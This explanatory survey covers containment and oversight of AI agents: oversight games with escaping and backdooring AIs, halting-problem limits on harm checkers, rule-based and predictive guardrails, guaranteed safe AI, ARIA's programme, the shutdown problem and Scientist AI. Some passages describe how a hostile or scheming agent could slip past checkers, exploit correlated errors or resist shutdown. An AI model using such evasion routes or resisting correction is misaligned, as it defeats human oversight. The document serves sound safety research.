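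$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They fitted lines to show how skill in each role rises with general ability.

In Mafia, a game of hidden roles, Guards and Houdinis both improved with general ability, but Guards improved faster. In a debate and in a simulated escape from an AI company, greater general ability helped the Guards but not the Houdinis. In the game where Houdini hides a backdoor in a program, Houdini's skill rose much faster than the Guard's, but only because more capable models wrote more backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those of weaker models.

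Engels and colleagues also studied oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the final Houdini is 400 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability, each point of general ability adds a point of skill in both roles, and the game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini. With one stage, the advantages cancel out and the Guard wins half the time. With two stages, each Guard has a net advantage of 200 points and wins 76 per cent of the time, so oversight succeeds with a probability of 0.76², or 58 per cent. With four stages, each Guard wins more often, but the probability that all four win falls to 52 per cent.

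They used the fitted lines to estimate the success rates in their own games when the overseen system is 400 points ahead and the number of stages is the best possible:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
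| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The debate figure is much higher than the other three, but a judge would be right half the time by tossing a coin. All four rates fall further as the gap grows.

These estimates are weak evidence about present systems because they extrapolate straight lines from models of early 2025 and earlier. Instructions in a prompt, not training, made the Houdinis hostile, and models that only act out an escape may be worse or better at a real one. The backdoors were also often obvious to people. The evidence that games differ is stronger, and it suggests that overseers can improve their chances by choosing a task where extra ability helps them more than it helps the attacker. None of the games let the Guard demand a proof. In the backdoor game, Houdini's program only had to pass a set of tests.

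### Whether any program can recognise harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) argues that no checker can do the job, however capable it is. The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

Suppose a perfect harm checker, $\mathrm{Harm}(R,D)$, always correctly determines whether program $R$ will harm humans when it runs on input $D$. Take any program $T$ and input $I$, and write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if $T$ stops on $I$. We could therefore use the harm checker to determine whether $T$ stops on $I$, for every $T$ and $I$, which Turing proved impossible. So there is no perfect harm checker,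 and Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee containment of a superintelligence.

The proof is correct, but it rules out less than the conclusion suggests. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that it applies only to arbitrary programs. It shows that no checker can correctly sort every possible program into harmful and harmless. A checker can avoid the problem by rejecting any program that nobody has proved safe, including the new program above whenever there is no proof that $T$ runs forever. Its only mistakes are then refusals of harmless programs, so in the terms of Kang and Kim's theorem, its "yes" is always right.

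Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, shows that this policy would refuse some safe programs. One example is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question in November 2026. A careful gatekeeper would have to refuse the program, although it is probably harmless. Adding rules can't remove all such cases. Pérez-Acle proves that any rulebook of $n$ bits that never approves an unsafe program also fails to approve some safe program of about $n$ bits, so a rulebook of a million bits would wrongly refuse some program of about 125 kilobytes.

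A gatekeeper can still be useful if it doesn't have to approve every safe program. Pérez-Acle divides programs into those the gatekeeper must admit, those it must refuse, and those it may treat either way. The gatekeeper then needs a checkable list that includes everything in the first group and nothing in the second. For example, it might have to admit every program that comes with a valid safety proof. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the undecidable cases proved to be adversarial rather than typical. A hostile planner could write such programs on purpose, but the gatekeeper would just refuse them.

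Limiting programs to a fixed number of steps is another way to make them checkable, because the checker can run each one in isolation for that many steps and see what happens. But Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must run for almost the full time limit on some programs. The verdict also holds only for the computer assumed in the check. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that a program too slow to do harm on one machine may be dangerous on another.

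The car's checker tests only whether the next action keeps the car in the safe set, which it can do in a fraction of a second. It doesn't have to predict what the planner's program will eventually do, so it doesn't face the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they doubt that a superintelligence so restricted could help with epidemics, poverty or climate change. The strength of this objection depends on how many useful actions can come with a proof, and a more capable planner should be able to supply more such actions. For example, people had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for over 160 years, but a small program could check Claude's proof of it.

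Refusing everything unproved has a more serious limit, because someone must first define safety precisely enough to prove it. In Alfonseca and colleagues' argument, harm is a single named operation in the program, but nobody can identify such an operation in a manipulative email or formally define a harmless one. A checker that required proof would therefore have to block all email. To let the planner send any, the checker's owners would have to rely on a person or a learned critic to judge each message, and a planner that understood people better than the judge did would have the advantage.

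## Rule-based limits on language-model agents

Companies already let language models send emails, move money and change databases, even though nobody can formally define a harmless email. A model that takes such actions is an agent, and it acts through tools, which are functions in other software. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call that names the tool and gives details such as the recipient and the amount. Engineers can build a safety envelope around an agent by checking each call before it runs.

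| Part of the envelope | Self-driving car | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Driving policy | Language model |
| Action | Steering and acceleration | Tool call |
| Specification | No collisions | Written rules, such as a spending limit |
| Checker | Test of distance and speed | Policy engine, a program that compares each call with the rules |
| World model | Equations of motion | Often no more than what the call itself states |
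| Backup | Braking | Refusing the call, or rolling back (undoing) earlier ones |

The safety theorem also applies to agents. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves that a policy engine can enforce a rule against every possible sequence of proposed actions, without ever blocking a sequence that complies, exactly when it can determine before each action whether that action would complete a violation. Such rules include a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission. A ban on emailing personal information to strangers is harder to enforce because the theorem assumes exact answers, and only a fallible judge can decide whether a text contains personal information.

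### How a rule works

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for writing such rules. One of their examples concerns bank transfers:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Suppose a user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, and the model writes a transfer call. AgentSpec intercepts the call before it runs and finds the rule for transfers. It then runs the rule's check, a short program that looks up whether the recipient is a verified family member. If Bob is the user's son, AgentSpec lets the transfer through. If Bob is a new colleague, AgentSpec pauses the agent and asks the user. The transfer goes ahead if the user agrees, and otherwise the task ends.

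A rule can also stop the task, run a predefined action instead, or report the violation to the model and prompt it for a new plan. Rules can trigger before an action, after a change in the agent's surroundings, or at the end of a task.

In tests with a simulated household robot, the agent without rules carried out between 15 and 79 per cent of the dangerous instructions in nine of ten hazard categories. With the rules it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 59 to 54 per cent. But the researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the same hazards used in the tests. OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for a programming agent after seeing a tenth of the cases, and those rules caught 87 per cent of the risky programs among the rest.

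### Exact rules in program code

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, measured how often agents break rules that ordinary code could enforce. They call such code a symbolic guardrail. For example, before an airline agent cancels a ticket, the code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer who asked.

A review of 80 sets of tests for agent safety found that 61 per cent stated no rules for the agent and another 24 per cent gave only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Two of the few with precise rules were τ²-Bench, in which the agent serves airline customers, and CAR-bench, in which it is a voice assistant in a car. For a third test, MedAgentBench, which involves medical records, the researchers had language models draft a policy. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements, and all but five of those needed only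 simple checks. The other 33 requirements concerned matters such as tone, invented facts and common sense.

The agent had the full policy in its instructions in every run. The table compares runs with and without code to enforce it:

| Test | Model | Unsafe runs without guardrails | Unsafe runs with guardrails | Tasks completed without guardrails | Tasks completed with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
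| Airline | GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 20% | 0% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant | GPT-5 | 21% | 0% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | GPT-5 | 23% | 0% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records, manipulative users | GPT-5 | 62% | 0% | Not measured | Not measured |

The agents completed more tasks with the guardrails than without them. The increase was statistically significant for the car assistant and the medical records but not for the airline, where GPT-5 completed only one more task out of 50. Hong and colleagues suggest that the agents improved because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining which requirement it violated, so it can try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

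Hong and colleagues counted violations only in the unguarded runs. They took the zeros for the guarded runs as true by construction, because the guardrails reject every call that breaks a coded rule. "Unsafe" covers only violations of rules that the code can check. CAR-bench has a broader score, based partly on a language model's judgment, for following the whole policy. With guardrails, that score rose from 0.83 to 0.97, so either some guarded runs still broke the policy or the judge made mistakes.

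In the airline test, the 20 per cent figure describes how GPT-5 behaved in 50 tasks (another 10 per cent of runs could not be classified). The 0 per cent figure follows from the code, so a different model would change only the 20 per cent. Newer models still break rules they have been given. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 made forbidden calls in 13 to 15 per cent of the episodes that contained a threat, despite having the policy. A separate model trained to guard against such calls let about 8 per cent through.

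### Guardrails that predict consequences

A policy engine that checks only the tool call can't detect harm that emerges several steps later. Predictive guardrails try to catch such harm by using a language model to forecast what an action will lead to. A car's checker uses its world model in a similar way, but that model relies on equations of motion rather than a language model's guess.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested four agent models on digital office work and simulated household tasks. These are the results without forecasts and with a guardrail that blocks an action when the forecast is bad:

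| Agent model | Safety score, office work (out of 100) | Completion score, office work (out of 100) | Household tasks confirmed as completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

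Blocking made all four models safer at office work, though two of them completed noticeably less of it. In the household, three of the four completed fewer tasks safely with blocking than without it. When the agent could consult the forecasts but also ignore them, the office safety score fell for two models. Blocking used about six times as many tokens in office work.

The forecasts may not have produced all of the gain. When Zhao and colleagues replaced them with irrelevant text for Qwen, the safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while the completion score fell by 10.5. Inverted forecasts gave a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without the completion score. In separate tests, several forecasting models missed many more of the risky actions when they had to predict beyond the next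 step.

These results show that protection depends heavily on having an exact rule. They don't contradict the results of Hong and colleagues, whose checks are exact and need no forecast.

### The agents were not trying to evade the rules

None of these three evaluations tested an agent that was trying to get past its guardrail. The danger in the AgentSpec tests came mainly from users who gave risky instructions. In the symbolic guardrail study, it came from the model's own mistakes and from simulated users, some of whom tried to talk the agent into breaking a rule. Zhao and colleagues describe no attempt by the agents to evade the forecasts. These agents were probably cooperative or indifferent towards their envelopes, although released models do sometimes look for gaps.

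The 0 per cent figure still holds for a hostile agent, as long as the code is correct and every call passes through it. The completion rates do not carry over, because a hostile agent need not do its job. The predictive guardrail's scores do not carry over either, because they are averages over the actions that ordinary agents proposed.

Even without an opponent, a rule engine's error rate depends heavily on where the actions come from. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 rules that flag an action when its text matches a dangerous pattern. The rules missed 6.1 per cent of the dangerous actions in a collection their developers had used to improve them, and 52.9 per cent in a collection from a field they were not written for. They are less exact than the airline check, which compares two customer numbers, because they rely on a command's wording, an imperfect guide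 to what the command will do. Yang also warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

Yang also tested whether adding a second checker helps. Two language models each missed 10.5 per cent of the dangerous actions, and 5.2 per cent got past both. If their errors had been independent, only about 1.1 per cent would have done so, but the models tended to fail on the same actions. The pattern rules and one of these models both missed only 7 of 560 actions, or 1.3 per cent, which is close to the rate expected from independent errors. Combining different kinds of checker therefore works well against ordinary errors, but an agent that knew of one of those seven actions could get it past both checkers every time.

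Exact rules can cover whole programs as well as simple calls. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) let the agent write programs only in a language that tracks what each program can affect. One of their agents compiles bibliographies and may save only entries from a trusted database. The language marks those entries as trusted, and the agent cannot create the mark. A type checker, which tests whether the parts of a program fit together, rejects any program the agent writes that would save something else.

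The guarantee no longer holds if the agent can act through a route that the checker doesn't cover. *ActPlane* (2026), which presents a system that enforces rules in the operating system, notes that existing tests examine guardrails only at the tool call. They don't test whether a rule still holds when the agent causes the same effect indirectly, for instance through another program that it starts.

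### Actions whose meaning depends on context

The effect of a tool call can depend on facts that are not in the call, whereas braking at 8 metres per second squared has much the same effect on a car whatever the driver intends. For example, AgentSpec's household robot may pour water onto a houseplant but not onto a laptop, so its rule for pouring lists the things that can safely get wet. When o1 wrote the rule instead, it banned pouring altogether.

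A list of rules can work when the relevant fact is simple. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a harder case, in which an agent has to free disk space. It finds a folder of backups labelled "active", misunderstands the label and deletes the only copies the company could use to restore its database. The agent has permission to delete files there, and the command is well formed, so an ordinary policy engine would allow it. A rule against deleting any backup would prevent the loss, but it would also stop the agent from clearing out old ones.

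He and Yu, who work at OpenKedge.io, propose that a varied panel of AI models should judge each change in context. In their test of 500 scenarios, excluding ambiguous ones, a single model approved 18.5 per cent of the unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3 per cent. The software that carries out a change can verify exactly that the panel approved it, but the approval is still a judgment. He and Yu acknowledge that models with similar training can make the same mistake, and that text hidden in a proposal could sway them.

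### Permitted steps that add up to harm

A car's checker can usually prevent a collision using only the present speeds and distances, but whether a tool call is harmful may depend on what the agent did an hour ago.

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, give the example of an agent that buys office supplies. It may not spend more than $100 on one purchase without approval, or more than $250 in a day. It makes three purchases of $90:

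| Purchase | Price | Total so far | Within $100 per purchase? | Within $250 per day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $90 | $90 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | $90 | $180 | Yes | Yes |
| Third | $90 | $270 | Yes | No |

A checker that evaluates each purchase separately allows all three, even though together they exceed the daily limit. Making it more accurate wouldn't help, because the third purchase looks exactly like the first. An agent can break the limit this way without bad intentions, by buying the three items on its shopping list.

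The remedy is to make the running total part of the state. If $T$ is the amount already spent today and $p$ the price of the next purchase, the checker should allow the purchase only if

$$p \le 100 \quad\text{and}\quad T + p \le 250$$

The safe set now consists of all totals up to $250, and the induction from the driving proof applies. The day starts with $T$ = 0, an allowed purchase keeps $T$ at or below 250, and a refused one leaves it unchanged, so even a hostile agent can't spend more than $250 in a day. It could still spend $250 just before midnight and $250 just after. Ten such agents with separate totals could together spend $2,500 in a day. The company has to decide whether either of these counts as harm, and the checker will enforce only the limit it has.

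A limit can also fail because the checker applies it too early. In another of Kurady and colleagues' examples, an insurer requires a manager to review any customer with more than $250,000 in past losses. The recorded losses are $210,000 when the checker runs, so it lets the application through. A later document raises the total to $285,000, but the checker doesn't run again, and the customer gets an automatic quote.

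Other harms build up in ways that a running total can't capture. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Misleading text in a supplier's note causes the agent to copy the full invoices into a report, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary. To catch this, the paper's checker records which files each new file came from. In a related approach, *ToolGuardian* (2026) can block network access after an agent has read sensitive files.

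Hossain and colleagues tested their checker on two small language models, each in 120 runs that included outside text meant to mislead the agent. Without the checker, the agents carried out forbidden actions in 52 and 58 runs. With it, they did so in 6 and 7, but completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. In a separate test, the checker detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 16 when the researchers removed its record of those steps. The agents in these runs were misled and were not trying to defeat the checker. Against an attack strategy fixed in advance, the checker detected 60 violations instead of 69.

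According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a checker can probably apply most rules using only a small summary of the agent's history, updated at each step. But engineers have to know in advance what to include in the summary. For spending, it is one number, but for a plan made up of emails, files and conversations, it could be almost anything the agent has done.

### When stopping does harm

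Refusing a tool call often works better than braking a car. A moving car can't pause while someone considers its next move, but a bank transfer can usually wait a few hours. Ray's theorem assumes that a blocked action has no outside effect, though Ray notes that this leaves out delays, repeated attempts and other side effects.

Those side effects matter when the agent is halfway through a task. If it has shut down a company's old web server and a rule then blocks it from starting the new one, the company has no website until someone intervenes. Restarting the old server would solve this, if the agent can do it, but the agent can't unsend an email or recover a file that has no copy. Ray shows that irreversible actions limit which rules a checker can enforce. For example, no checker of this kind can guarantee that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. Once the money has gone,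 the checker can't force the confirmation to arrive, and blocking payments would also stop those that would have been confirmed.

A refusal also changes what the agent does next. Ray's experiments exposed an agent to instructions planted in outside text to misuse it, while a small language model checked its calls. The strictest checker cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78 per cent of calls, and task success fell from 25 to 18 per cent. Across 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this checker and 5 succeeded only with it. For a more lenient checker, the figures were 29 and 22. Blocking one step sometimes led the agent to take another that did the damage. A scheming agent would also learn where the limits are from the error messages that helped the airline agent correct itself.

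Asking a person to approve actions avoids some of these problems, provided that the person notices what is wrong. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review proposed actions, half of them unsafe. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval request approved 55 per cent of the unsafe actions. Those who saw the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5 per cent. Those who saw a display that connected the relevant steps approved 24.2 per cent, although the groups were too small to rule out chance for this last improvement. Volunteers took about twice as long to decide with either of the fuller displays, and an agent that makes hundreds of calls a day would give them far more to read.

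## Whether to rely on an envelope around an agent that opposes it

A company that deploys an AI agent usually can't rule out that the agent will work against its envelope. Some AI safety researchers want to build envelopes that can contain any AI, while others think nobody should run an AI that needs to be contained. A group around the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants the checker to be a very capable AI without goals.

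### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio and Stuart Russell, call their approach "guaranteed safe AI". It has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which serves as the checker. The AI can affect the world only through outputs that pass the verifier, and each approval comes with a proof or a limit on the probability of harm. Because the guarantee concerns the output, it would hold even if nobody understood how the AI worked.

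They argue that testing can't provide this kind of assurance. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Bridges became much safer once engineers understood the theory behind them. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with less than 0.4 per cent per decade later.

For an AI that opposes its envelope, the argument needs four premises:

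1. The world model covers every effect that matters to the specification, or allows for a wider range of effects than can really occur.
2. The specification covers the harms that people care about and sets an acceptable level of risk.
3. The verifier can establish that useful outputs meet the specification.
4. The AI has no way to affect the world that bypasses the verifier.

The third premise looks much stronger than it did in 2024, because AI can now find very long proofs that a small program can check. The dispute is mainly about the first two premises.

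Dalrymple and colleagues add that it should be possible to satisfy the specification completely, to "relieve optimisation pressure". If the specification requires an AI to make deaths on a road as rare as possible, the AI can always gain by searching further, and may end up exploiting a mistake in how the system counts deaths. If the specification instead requires the risk of a death on each trip to stay below one in a billion, the AI gains nothing by searching further once it meets that limit. But this removes only the pressure that comes from the specification. An optimizing planner still searches for a higher score on its task, and a scheming planner still pursues a goal that nobody wrote down, so both can keep looking for gaps.

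The main objection to the first premise is that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee, as in their (1−ε)ⁿ formula. For people, who are especially hard to predict, they suggest modelling a set of possible behaviours and requiring safety under all of them. This is sound, but it can leave few actions the AI is allowed to take. If the model allows the reader of an email to react in any way, the verifier can't approve any email.

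They also argue that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which means that sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That is a good reason to think such models can exist, but the checker might not have one. The AI also has an easier task, because it needs to be right about only one plan, while the checker has to be right about every plan the AI might propose.

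Finally, they point out that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but developers who train an AI not to want to cause harm rely on assumptions about its goals, and they don't need a complete model of the ways it could cause harm.

### Whether anyone can model the danger

In a detailed 2024 critique of guaranteed safe AI, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that a proof about the physical world is only as good as the description it starts from. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults, not that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. By that estimate,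 perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson's main example is proving that a DNA sequence can't harm people, which he thinks would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading research group simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from a detailed description of the body. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain would produce about a million times as much.

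He also noted that even with a perfect model, a buyer can't easily confirm that a machine matches the design described in the proof. Someone may have added a hidden component, or the factory may have made a mistake.

Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, agreed with most of the specific points but drew a different conclusion. He wants engineers to design systems to be provably safe, rather than try to verify whatever systems exist, and to have those systems refuse any request from an AI that doesn't come with a proof that it follows the rules. He also argued that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday events, and that engineers can prove things about a system without simulating it.

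His example is a weight on a spring. Suppose the weight is 1 kilogram, the spring's stiffness is 100 newtons per metre, and someone pulls the weight 10 centimetres from its resting point and lets go. Without friction, its total energy stays at

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5 \text{ joules}$$

so it can never move more than 10 centimetres from its resting point or go faster than 1 metre per second. This holds for ever, and nobody has to calculate the weight's path. The safe set of a car works in much the same way. But one critic replied that such neat shortcuts are unlikely to exist for large neural networks, and Omohundro agreed that the detailed behaviour of intelligent systems would be hard to predict. He thought that people could still prove that such systems stay within set limits.

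The strength of Dickson's DNA example depends on the claim to be proved. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Dickson's objection is weak here, because the proof requires no simulation of a human body. It is strong against their proposal for an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. The synthesiser proof, however, relies on a list of forbidden products, and a hostile AI could look for a dangerous one that isn't on it.

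Harm to other people's computers raises a similar problem. A supporter of verified software pointed out that a program might send an ordinary series of requests to a database server and trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover the code of every system the program could reach. Omohundro proposes verifying the servers too, although he expects the transition to be difficult and dangerous.

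Events since then have supported part of each case. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI has gone well beyond that. Dickson accepted that AI would help with proofs, but doubted that it would soon help much with models and specifications. Recent mathematical proofs don't settle that question, because definitions in mathematics are exact from the start.

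### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple led until 2026. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a verifiable "gatekeeper".

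In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million award for developing the machine-learning part of the gatekeeper. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous 12 months had exceeded his expectations. He now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive without ARIA's help. The money went to tools that people and AI agents can use to write specifications and check proofs.

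ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and made cybersecurity its priority. According to the *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. It had hypothesised that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but rapid progress disproved this.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she says the plan changed because AI had progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with secure software. She cites an earlier American programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Proofs for large systems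 have taken too much work, but she expects AI to change that.

In the latest version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles. A separate team will attack each finished system.

These reasons concern timing and politics, so the change of course is not evidence that the method fails. But every envelope protects people only from the AI inside it, and the change does reflect that limit. A verified server is protected even from capable models that other developers release without a gatekeeper, provided that the proof's assumptions hold. The new plan doesn't remove the need for trustworthy AI. Ammann writes that AI agents can help with proofs without being trusted blindly, but that how much they can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

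### The non-adversarial principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, proposed a rule that would make the envelope much less important. According to Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, people should design an advanced AI so that it never conflicts with its human operators. In particular, they should never run a computation that searches for ways to harm them and then try to stop it from succeeding.

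Yudkowsky argues that if an AI wants something that its envelope blocks, it will search for a way around the envelope. The envelope then protects people only if the search fails, and they can't be confident that it will, because a more capable AI may consider kinds of strategy that nobody imagined. For example, an AI on a computer disconnected from every network might send mobile-phone signals by using the computer's memory in a certain pattern. Since everything an AI does, including this search, results from code that people chose to run, Yudkowsky concludes that they should make sure the search never starts.

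Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways to keep an AI from doing harm:

| Approach | If the AI gains internet access | If people want to shut the AI down |
|---|---|---|
| Directing: the AI wants to do the right thing | It uses the internet well | It wants the shutdown button to work |
| Limiting: the AI doesn't think or act in areas where its goals may be wrong | It ignores the internet until its programmers approve | It makes no plans that involve the button |
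| Opposing: people try to stop an AI that would do harm if it could | People have to cut the connection and shield the computer | People have to cut off the electricity |

Putting a safety envelope around a hostile planner is a way of opposing it. Limiting an AI means restricting what it thinks about, though this may look similar to giving a checker a list of permitted actions. A hostile AI behind such a list looks for a way around it, which a limited AI doesn't do.

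Arbital still recommends opposing measures as a last resort, and compares them to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor. Engineers build the shell in case the core melts down, but having it doesn't make a meltdown acceptable. Developers should likewise design an AI to be safe without an envelope, and add one as a backup.

Suppose an envelope stops nine out of ten hostile AIs. If developers knowingly run a hostile AI inside it, they face a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If their earlier work has left only a 5 per cent chance that the AI is hostile, the envelope reduces the risk of disaster to 0.5 per cent. An envelope used as a last resort also serves as an alarm. Developers who expected no conflict should treat an attempted escape as proof that one of their assumptions was wrong, and find out which. However, a scheming AI might not set off the alarm until it expected to succeed.

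The most serious objection to the principle is that nobody knows how to follow it, as Arbital largely acknowledges. An AI that is only trying to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. Each attempt to correct this creates another conflict. If its designers reward it for having a shutdown button, it has a reason to keep the button but stop anyone from pressing it. If they give it the goal of shutting down whenever people want it to, it has a reason to influence what people want. And if it is willing to shut down when they press the button, it may first build a second AI to fetch the coffee. Developers also can't reliably tell whether they have succeeded, since current tests can't rule out scheming.

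Defenders of the principle can reply that the difficulty of directing an AI doesn't make opposing it safe. If developers can neither direct an AI nor safely oppose it, they can choose not to run it. This position is consistent, but it means giving up the AI's benefits, and competitors may not make the same choice.

The argument is also weaker for some tasks than others, because it depends on people being unable to confirm that the AI's search will find no way around the envelope. If its premises hold, a proof can confirm this for a car's collision checker, but nobody can confirm it for an agent that writes emails and programs.

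### An AI without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed building an AI, called Scientist AI, that only explains and predicts. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, is now developing it. People could use it for research instead of an agent, which would remove the hostile planner. They could also use it to check the actions of agents they don't trust.

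*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system with as much intelligence as possible, few ways to affect the world and no goals. The proposal relies on the idea that an AI needs all three to be a dangerous agent. One part of the system, the generator, suggests hypotheses and explanations. The design allows it to be biased or even misleading, because a neutral estimator judges how likely each of its statements is to be true.

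Two features of the training are meant to keep the estimator neutral. The first is that the training data records who said what. If someone filled the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would learn to repeat them. The estimator's data would record only that certain people had made the claim, so the estimator would learn about those people and not necessarily about the Earth. Similarly, it should be able to learn about people's goals without adopting them.

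The second feature is that training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. An AI rewarded for those effects could learn to make predictions that bring them about. This matters for a guardrail because its estimate determines whether an action goes ahead. If it predicts harm and the agent stops, the harm doesn't happen and the prediction looks wrong. The guardrail therefore has to estimate what would happen if the action went ahead. Fornasiere and colleagues describe answering such hypothetical questions accurately as an open problem.

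Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal version of the safety argument. Before approving an action, the guardrail compares the probability of harm if the system acts, $p_1$, with the probability if it does nothing, $p_0$. It blocks the action if

$$\log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

When both probabilities are small, this is nearly a limit on their ratio. With natural logarithms and $\alpha$ = 2.3, the guardrail blocks actions that make harm more than about ten times as likely. If the risk from doing nothing is one in a million, the guardrail allows an action that raises it to one in 200,000 but blocks one that raises it to one in 50,000.

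The paper then addresses how likely training is to produce a predictor that helps cause a disaster. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Very few of the possible predictors do this by chance, and training does not directly favour them. Suppose a disaster requires ten separate underestimates, each of which happens by accident 1 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the probability of all ten is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 10²⁰. The proof uses the same idea, but it is more general and depends on assumptions about training.

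The argument covers a misaligned predictor. It explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, and deliberate misuse by people. It also measures safety against the best prediction the available data supports, which may differ from what actually happens. Much of the system does not exist yet. For example, the paper sets requirements for the step that records who said what, but gives no finished method for it.

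### When a capable agent chooses the actions

An agent that wants to get past the guardrail can choose a harmful action that the guardrail mistakenly approves, so it doesn't need coordinated errors. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 100. An agent that can submit 1,000 different harmful actions has a 99.996 per cent chance of getting at least one through, if the errors are independent. If its overseers shut it down after the first rejected attempt, its chance falls to 1 per cent. But an agent that can predict the guardrail's mistakes needs only one attempt, so limiting the number of attempts wouldn't protect against it.

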